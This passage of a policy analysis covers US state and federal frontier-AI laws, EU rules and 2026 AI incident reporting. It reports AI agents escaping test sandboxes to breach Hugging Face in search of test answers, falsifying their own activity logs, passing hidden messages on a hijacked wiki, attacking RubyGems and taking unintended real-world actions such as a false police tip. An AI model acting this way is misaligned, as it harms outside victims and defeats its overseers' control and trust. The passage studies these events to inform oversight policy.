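Even so, SB 53 requires more than paperwork, because a large developer has to comply with the framework it publishes. A developer that breaks its own safety policy can now be fined, even where this might previously have been legal. The framework has to explain how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally, and address the possibility that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk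 from internal use. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

Most of these duties apply before anyone has been hurt. The internal-use summaries also give officials some information about models the public may never see, but companies write the summaries themselves and the state keeps them confidential.

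### Outside audits in New York and Illinois

An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Fierce opposition ended the audit requirement, and the whistleblower protection was also dropped. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 still barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but the amendments that set its final text removed this ban and adopted California's thresholds. Because New York's legislators had voted for a binding limit before it was negotiated away, its removal doesn't show that a legislature would reject one.

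The final act also omits rules for distilled models, smaller models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. New York's drafters probably added those rules because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. They may have dropped them because rules tied to one technique could miss small but powerful models built in other ways. Some deletions improve a bill and are not concessions to industry.

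Illinois kept a requirement for a yearly audit by an independent third party in its frontier AI bill, SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the bill as following the template of California and New York with several additions. The audit is the most important addition, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in the other two states. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia, a software vendor.

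It isn't clear why the audit survived there. Legislators voted in May 2026, the month after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to find security flaws, and that may have made outside checks easier to defend. Delaying the audits probably helped too. They start a year after most of the law takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that this will give specialists about a year and a half to build the auditing expertise the law requires.

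The auditors will assess whether a developer has complied with the law, and the company will publish a redacted version of their report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. This is real verification, but much of what the law requires is that the company follow its own framework. A company could therefore pass the audit by promising little and doing it, or fail by missing part of an ambitious plan.

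CSIS warns that SB 315 also places duties on third-party evaluators, who may face penalties, and that this could discourage the small independent groups that now do much of the testing. A few large accounting or consulting firms might then do most of it.

The EU has had a similar argument over outside evaluation. The AI Act lets developers evaluate their own models or use outside evaluators. The Code of Practice requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Industry complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

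### Explaining the resemblance

Supporters of these laws often treat their similarity as a sign of agreement. Hayden, in *New IFS Report on State AI Laws*, argues that state AI laws express a growing consensus among Americans and do not form the "patchwork" that the Trump administration complains of. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois "harmonized approaches". The Illinois vote and the polls in the previous section support this view, as does Michigan's bill, which would require audits and comes from a Republican.

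But the laws are not independent of one another. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), the three state laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". CSIS found that legislators coordinated across states and that many of the same civil society groups, some with the same funders, were involved in both the American bills and the EU Code. Bengio supported SB 1047, began helping to lead work on the Code shortly after the veto, and reviewed the March 2025 draft of the California Report. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the report and was vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency. Largely the same companies gave advice everywhere, because few can afford to build frontier models.

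People also move between the groups that propose rules, enforce them and have to obey them. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie paper by Ziosi and others, lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a contributor. He was one of the three leaders of the California Report and has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. These moves are hard to avoid in a field this small and are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they make the three states' choice of the same measures weaker evidence than if each state had arrived at them separately.

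The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* is more hostile to the spread of frontier rules from state to state, which it treats as the transmission of misguided mandates. Copying can spread mistakes, but legislators in each state still had to vote for the text, and Illinois changed it.

CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" that everyone involved could agree to. It also suggests that SB 53 had a lock-in effect, because bills elsewhere quickly moved toward its narrower terms after California passed it. This account fits the deletions better than the other explanations. Many of the advocates who spread the template had also pushed for audits, so their influence can't explain why two states dropped the audits, but opposition from companies can. The overlap in people does explain why so much of the wording is the same.

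Illinois is the main evidence against the view that agreement produces only lowest-common-denominator rules. Its legislators started with California's final text and added one of the measures California had dropped. A single state doesn't establish a trend, but in this case a disclosure law did become stricter as it spread.

### What SB 53 leaves unchecked

In late 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group called the law a good first step for transparency but objected to Congress copying it.

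Its main complaint is that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks. The attorney general would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion, so only fairly egregious violations might lead to action. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, instead describes the law as one that trusts companies to design their safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify what they claim. The statute supports the more sceptical reading. Under its reporting provisions, the Office of Emergency Services must receive, protect and review information, including developers' incident reports, but has no duty to inspect a model or a company's records.

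Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that SB 53 sets no standard for how good a framework must be. Under the law's wording, a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also abandon a commitment later by publishing a new framework and a justification within 30 days. Companies would still face some reputational pressure, but the quality of existing frameworks gives little reason to rely on it. CSIS cites ratings by SaferAI, a group that assesses companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34% and all were rated weak or very weak.

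Two other gaps matter more for a national law. SB 53 gives no agency the power to update the rules as the technology changes, though it provides for yearly recommendations to the legislature. It also includes no emergency powers. If a company discovered that a model already in use posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the law itself would not require it to reduce that risk. California can amend its law fairly easily, but Congress can take years to update a statute even when most members agree.

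The best defence of SB 53 is that a stricter bill might have failed again. Governor Newsom had vetoed one from the same legislator the year before. CSIS finds a similar pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom's signing statement presented the law as a blueprint for other states. Newsom also said that it "does a little, not enough". The law's findings acknowledge that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed.

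This defence is weaker because no one knows which concessions were necessary. Illinois passed an audit requirement by huge margins eight months after Newsom signed SB 53. Perhaps California's law made that possible by showing that developers could accept the rest of the template, or California may have conceded more than it had to. Illinois had a different governor and voted after the news about Mythos, so the comparison can't settle the question.

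### Whether a federal law would become a ceiling

Pre-emption means that a law at a higher level of government displaces laws below it. A federal reporting law could set only a minimum, leaving states free to require more, or it could also set a maximum. California and Illinois have already pre-empted local rules. California's SB 53 blocks local rules aimed at how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state.

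In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then turned to an executive order, which in December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would pre-empt "cumbersome" state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, then combined pre-emption with duties for developers in their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft borrowed heavily from the states. It kept California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, protected whistleblowers and required large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws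 that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The line between development and use would have been hard to draw because a state law about chatbots, for example, might require changes to a model's training.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

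In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It divides developers into tiers, and those in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
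| Large frontier | Also has over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports to the government at least every six months |

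On most points this is much stricter than the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, noted that the deadline had fallen from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The definition of an incident is also wider than California's, so a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

The bill also addresses the complaint that companies set their own standards. A Commerce Department official would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Licensed verifiers would judge whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would have to rely heavily on judgement, because the chance of a disaster that has never happened is harder to estimate than the benefits of a widely used model.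 Still, they would have to decide whether a company's precautions were adequate, while a compliance auditor would only need to check whether the company had kept its promises.

The bill also includes a binding limit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary found again that the risk remained. Developers could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court, but violating one could cost $10 million a day. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other law to halt a model on the same grounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases under unspecified criteria.

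In exchange, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for this restriction. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt existing state laws. A court might have to decide how much weight to give the summary.

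If the bill does displace those laws, state duties could end before the federal ones begin. The pre-emption section has no delayed starting date, while the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. Employees might also lose whistleblower protection, since the summary lists none, although the June draft included it. State protections might survive because the pre-emption section covers disclosures by developers and does not mention their employees, but the bill leaves this unclear.

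Another provision could weaken the law over time by letting the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods allowed small companies to build dangerous models below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover those companies. States could not impose their own reporting or audit requirements on them.

The ceiling would therefore be well above current state laws, and most developers would face stricter duties once it took full effect. The drawback would come later, when a state wanted to try something Congress had not thought of. If Congress had enacted SB 53's terms in 2025 with this kind of pre-emption, Illinois could not have added its audit in 2026. Under the bill, states could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general consumer law, and their attorneys general could choose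 to receive federal incident reports and sue developers for violations.

The sponsors respond that developers need a single standard. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes the bill as a clear national rule for the few companies building the most powerful models. Complying with several state laws that have different deadlines and auditors would cost those companies money without necessarily making anyone safer. But the three existing laws are similar enough that this cost is probably modest so far. The argument would be stronger if more states added their own requirements.

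Other federal proposals make different trade-offs. *Be It Enacted*, a draft law published with a commentary, combines permanent transparency duties with a three-year pause, called a "learning period", during which existing general laws would still apply to AI. The pause would end automatically, giving Congress a reason to revisit the question. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues for certified outside auditors and serious civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also each published a blueprint.

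Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees the same day, and it lists no later action. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

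## How incident reporting has worked since 2025

California began requiring AI incident reports on January 1, 2026, and on August 2 the European Commission gained the power to enforce its own reporting rule. Between those dates, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers, took over a disused website and disrupted a public software registry. Victims, outside researchers and the companies disclosed these events, so what happened can be compared with what the laws required anyone to report.

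### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products, because they would have hidden the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the open internet. The agents reached it anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

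Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, though it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, eight days after the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events on July 20 and publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face about the breach on July 16, evidently without realising that its own agents had caused it.

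In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent reaching the internet when it should not have been able to, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant that access was. If the law had required developers to report near misses, OpenAI would have had one to report about six weeks before the breach.

### What California's law required

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. The breach caused neither physical harm nor catastrophic damage, so only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have applied.

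KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* may go too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is for tests designed to bring out deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Herbosch notes that some agents falsified the records of their own activity, so a lawyer could argue that the reporting requirement for deception applied. But OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it's hard to see how a regulator could prove that the judgment a company made within fifteen days was wrong.

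It is also unclear whether the model mainly responsible for the breach was above SB 53's computing threshold. OpenAI has described this internal research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), which researches how law should deal with advanced AI, finds in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that public data don't confirm which side of the threshold the internal model was on.

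According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the breach, and none of these incidents triggered the California law. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but the work was not finished.

### What European law required

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Legislators wrote the Act's definition of "serious incident" for AI systems built for a specific purpose, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

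Herbosch applies each part of the definition to the breach and finds that only harm to property could plausibly fit. Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure in EU law, and there is no public evidence of a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. But "property" seems to mean physical objects in this part of the Act, and the agents damaged none. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report, based on the wording of the Act alone.

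The broader European definition, which includes serious cybersecurity breaches, comes from the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice. The guidelines' examples include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The second example implies that a model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, requires a report if a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to a serious cybersecurity breach. Under this definition, OpenAI probably did have to report. But the guidelines only set out how the Commission reads the Act, and the Code is voluntary, so a court could reject both.

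The Act also may not cover the internal model that led the attack, because its duties apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market and OpenAI never intended to release that one. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents were also involved, and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had released Sol on July 9, after the agents had started work but before they got into Hugging Face's systems. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the internal model's part in it. If all the agents had run on the internal model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

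OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but this doesn't establish that it had to. A company that is unsure of its duty may report to be safe. OpenAI also had little to lose by reporting, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. No court has ruled on the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), legal experts still disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents.

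According to the same article, which relays a report by Euronews, the AI Office then judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents to be insufficient. By mid-October it had formally asked both companies for more information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that since August the Office has also been able to run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but that companies still do not have to disclose how they decided that a test was conclusive or when to stop testing. Even so, the AI Office could press for answers in a way that SB 53 does not allow Californian officials to.

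### Incidents that outsiders found

The case of RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download Ruby software, is a harder test of incident reporting because OpenAI did not come forward. On May 12, its maintainers suspended new sign-ups while they dealt with hundreds of malicious packages. On September 11, three independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and said that OpenAI had not told RubyGems of any connection. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds their case convincing, partly because the agents behaved like others that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own.

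OpenAI later said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

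That is possible, but OpenAI may not have known about the attack. Willison thinks either OpenAI could not find it in its own records, even after the Hugging Face breach, or it found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. A stricter legal definition would help only in the second case. The researchers also found that some packages tried to steal users' credentials, but it isn't clear whether any succeeded. A failed theft would be a near miss, and the EU rules don't make clear whether companies have to report those.

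Researchers also found that OpenAI's agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, writing about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on September 5, and Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI told the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed a filing but would not give its date, while Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Because the filings are secret, outsiders can't resolve this disagreement. In another case Herbosch mentions, a June breach of an Australian government health portal, OpenAI has not said whether it made a report.

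### Event, detection and notice

In October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government about the episode. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the police case to distinguish the date of an incident from the dates when a company detects it and tells those affected. The table applies this distinction to four of the year's incidents.

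| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Developer told those affected or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems attack (OpenAI) | May | Not public | After the researchers' report of September 11 |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Weeks before September 5 | September 5 |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | From July 11 | July 19 to 20 | July 21 |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |

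The Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months, but almost all of it passed before Anthropic noticed anything. Anthropic then told them within a couple of weeks at most. Most of the delay in the Hugging Face case also came before discovery, as OpenAI took more than a week to notice the breach and about two days to disclose it. Legal deadlines usually run from discovery, so in cases like these the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois achieves little more than California's fifteen-day limit. A company that monitors its agents poorly will also discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report.

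Better monitoring would probably have made more difference than a shorter deadline. OpenAI did not run its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning on the tests in July. It estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. LawAI wants any broader reporting requirement to also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company can't benefit from failing to look for them.

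### OpenAI's own disclosure policy

OpenAI responded to the criticism by setting rules for itself. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, explains what kinds of misbehaviour the company will disclose, how it will decide and what each report will contain. "Misalignment" here means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. OpenAI published the framework with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an accompanying process for staff to report safety issues internally.

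OpenAI's policy covers incidents that the laws mostly miss, in which a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. The Next Web had pointed out that European rules set no obvious deadline for reporting such incidents. OpenAI can now publish them without first deciding whether they meet a legal definition. But it also chooses which incidents qualify, and it could drop the policy if disclosure became embarrassing or helped a competitor. In California, the policy would become enforceable if OpenAI wrote it into its SB 53 safety framework.

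OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 and called for common global reporting standards. A company that has already disclosed its worst incident has an interest in making its competitors do the same. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers did not show that they had had no such incidents. On November 30, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

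### Proposals to rewrite California's rule

Executive Order N-9-26 directs California's Government Operations Agency to consult the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and recommend changes to state law. These changes include a new definition of "critical safety incident" that would cover losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. LawAI has proposed detailed amendments in response.

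| | SB 53 now | LawAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | Events such as an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not they cause harm |
| Near misses | Mostly left out | Included, with anything else the developer believes bears materially on public safety, health or national security |
| Models covered | Those that took over 10²⁶ operations to train | Any foundation model of a frontier developer, including internal models and those still in training |
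| Content | The date, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description | The state can direct the developer to investigate further; the developer keeps evidence for five years |
| Who may see it | Governor, legislature, federal government and appropriate state agencies; the public gets a yearly summary | Also agencies in other states; confidential alerts to exposed developers; anonymised findings for the public |
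| Investigation | General state powers only | Office of Emergency Services can compel records and testimony, examine systems and publish findings |

The first row would make the most difference. A developer can see that its model has attacked another company, but it can't observe a "materially increased catastrophic risk", so LawAI's trigger would be much easier to apply and enforce. But LawAI's reportable events include any circumvention by a model of its developer's controls, however minor. OpenAI found that its agents probed the limits of their test environments more and more often during one training run. If every successful attempt needed its own report, a single run might produce a great many reports, most of them trivial. The amendment would probably need a minimum level of seriousness, which would bring back part of the judgement LawAI wants to remove.

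LawAI would handle near misses differently, requiring a developer to report any it considers important. This avoids penalising a company for an honest misjudgement, but a company could also defend not reporting an event by claiming it had thought the event minor. The state would need internal messages or a whistleblower to prove otherwise. According to Hoefer, a paper by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

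Extending the duty to all of a developer's models deals with two problems. The Hugging Face breach showed that a model nobody plans to sell can do damage outside the company. Training methods are also becoming more efficient, so LawAI expects models below California's computing threshold to overtake today's most capable ones soon. Herbosch similarly proposes that companies report incidents involving purely internal models if the effects within the EU are substantial, but he isn't sure that the Act as written would support this.

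OpenAI's disclosures show why an incident report needs more than one short description. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that one of the models responsible was a "pre-release" model, which suggested it would be released. A week later, the company said the model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. This detail is central to whether EU law applied. Three days after the first announcement, Fortune (2026) was still listing basic questions OpenAI had not answered, including whether failures in its internal controls had allowed the breach.

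OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26, the same day that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation. Some matters remained undisclosed even then, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A report filed within California's fifteen-day deadline would have reached the state about three weeks before OpenAI's full report came out. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report later but doesn't require it to, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a follow-up.

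Information sharing is the least developed part of the California system. The state can't warn other developers about what it learns from a report, even though they may run their tests on similar equipment with similar weaknesses. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim of an incident. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that state data breach laws might require this, but only if the incident exposed certain kinds of personal information.

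The secrecy also makes the system hard to evaluate. Developers report confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and the public will get its first official account of these reports in the yearly summaries that SB 53 calls for starting in January 2027. Outsiders can't yet tell how many reports California has received, if any. In the EU, only the report on Hugging Face and the disputed one on the wiki are publicly known.

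A database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded a rise of almost 50% in AI incidents between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The database draws on news coverage, so it can't show how many incidents companies kept to themselves.

### The federal response in October 2026

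Merken and Scarcella found in mid-September that no federal law generally required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but a frightening test result may not meet that standard. One bill in Congress would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

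The White House was the first to act after Anthropic's October disclosures. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Congress had passed no reporting law to back this demand, so it's unclear what penalty a company would face for ignoring it. But developers depend on the government's goodwill in many other matters, so an informal demand from the White House may influence them more than a state fine of $1 million.

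The day after that meeting, the federal agencies NIST (national standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity) published the most careful definitions so far. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that was not a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

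The word "uninstructed" separates control incidents from ordinary misuse. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, the agent has followed an instruction, so the agencies would not treat its behaviour as the primary cause. By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was plainly a control incident, and the false police tip and the visa applications probably were too, although SB 53 covered none of the three. The federal definition also covers actions other than hacking, such as unauthorised payments or contact with outsiders.

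The guidance asks companies to decide in advance how to score an incident's severity. This could help with the problem of volume, though the agencies say severity scores need more work. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence, set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them, coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. All of these steps are voluntary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, lists incident information sharing among the subjects for further work.

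The federal guidance could eventually replace part of the California system. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. Developers could then comply with the state law by following the federal standard, even if it didn't require them to report to California. This would reduce duplication for companies, but the state might learn less about incidents than it does now.

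### Lawsuits and reports of little use

In a December 2025 Bloomberg Government article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected that overly sweeping reporting requirements burden developers and can yield information that isn't very useful. He also said that reports could expose companies to litigation. He preferred to limit reporting to critical incidents that involve very specific capabilities.

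SB 53 is a reasonable test of the first objection, because its reporting duty is about as narrow as Thierer could want. In 2026 it missed every major incident that became public over the summer. Some supporters of reporting had also proposed too narrow a duty. The Future Society, a nonprofit campaigning for a national incident database, suggested compulsory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, with voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. A company could have left the Hugging Face breach unreported under that scheme too. The year's events therefore favour a wider duty than either side proposed in 2025, but they don't show that officials could make good use of the many more reports it would bring.

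The objection about lawsuits is more serious. A useful report states what failed, when the company found out and which precautions fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same facts. OpenAI's August report includes several of them, such as the admission that a team had noticed warning signs in late May. Legal action is a realistic prospect in such cases. LawAI has published an argument that prosecutors should test whether the main federal anti-hacking law applies when AI agents break into other companies' systems, and that Congress should extend the law to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins. California's attorney general has access to incident reports and also enforces SB 53.

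Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that reporting can reduce a company's legal risk. In court a company has to show that it acted reasonably, and taking part in industry-wide monitoring and learning from reported incidents would be evidence of that. This argument is persuasive for a company that acted on what it learned, but it gives little reason to report to a company whose report would reveal that it overlooked a warning. Other developers could learn the most from reports of that kind.

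OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that the fear of lawsuits is exaggerated. The victim had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. Anthropic's disclosures about the visa applications and the police tip are better evidence that companies will sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts, although neither incident seems to have caused the kind of loss that leads to a large claim.

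A safe harbour is the usual way to encourage candid reporting, and aviation has long used one. Its effect depends on what it protects. The EU's Code provides only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a regulator can still act on the facts in it. Herbosch suggests that the AI Office could announce that it will treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and respond more with monitoring than with penalties. Full protection from sanctions would encourage more candour, but a company might then escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it promptly.

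None of these European options would stop a victim from suing. A legislature could bar incident reports as evidence in court while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence. Such a rule would have done little harm to Hugging Face's case, because it detected the attack and kept its own records. It would have hurt the RubyGems maintainers more, because they did not know for four months whose agents had attacked them, and most of the evidence is in OpenAI's records.

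## How sharing models with governments before release has worked

When developers share information about a model with the government before release, officials can study the model while its developer can still change it or hold it back. The experts surveyed in 2023 supported this sharing less strongly than incident reporting, but in the United States it has come closer to a binding limit. In June 2026, the federal government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and, two weeks later, had OpenAI restrict a launch.

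### What a government receives and what it may do

Officials learn more from access to a model than from anything else a developer can share before release, because they can choose the tests. Notice of a release may contain little more than a date, but it gives officials time to object.

| Arrangement | What the government receives | Authority | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Voluntary agreements | Advise the developer; inform other agencies |
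| US executive order of June 2026 | Access for up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Voluntary framework | Help choose the partners |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models for testing before and after release | Voluntary agreements | Advise developers and ministers; publish some findings |
| EU Code of Practice | A written report on each model, normally by the time of release | The AI Act, with a voluntary code for the details | Ask for more, run its own tests, require changes, fine the company |

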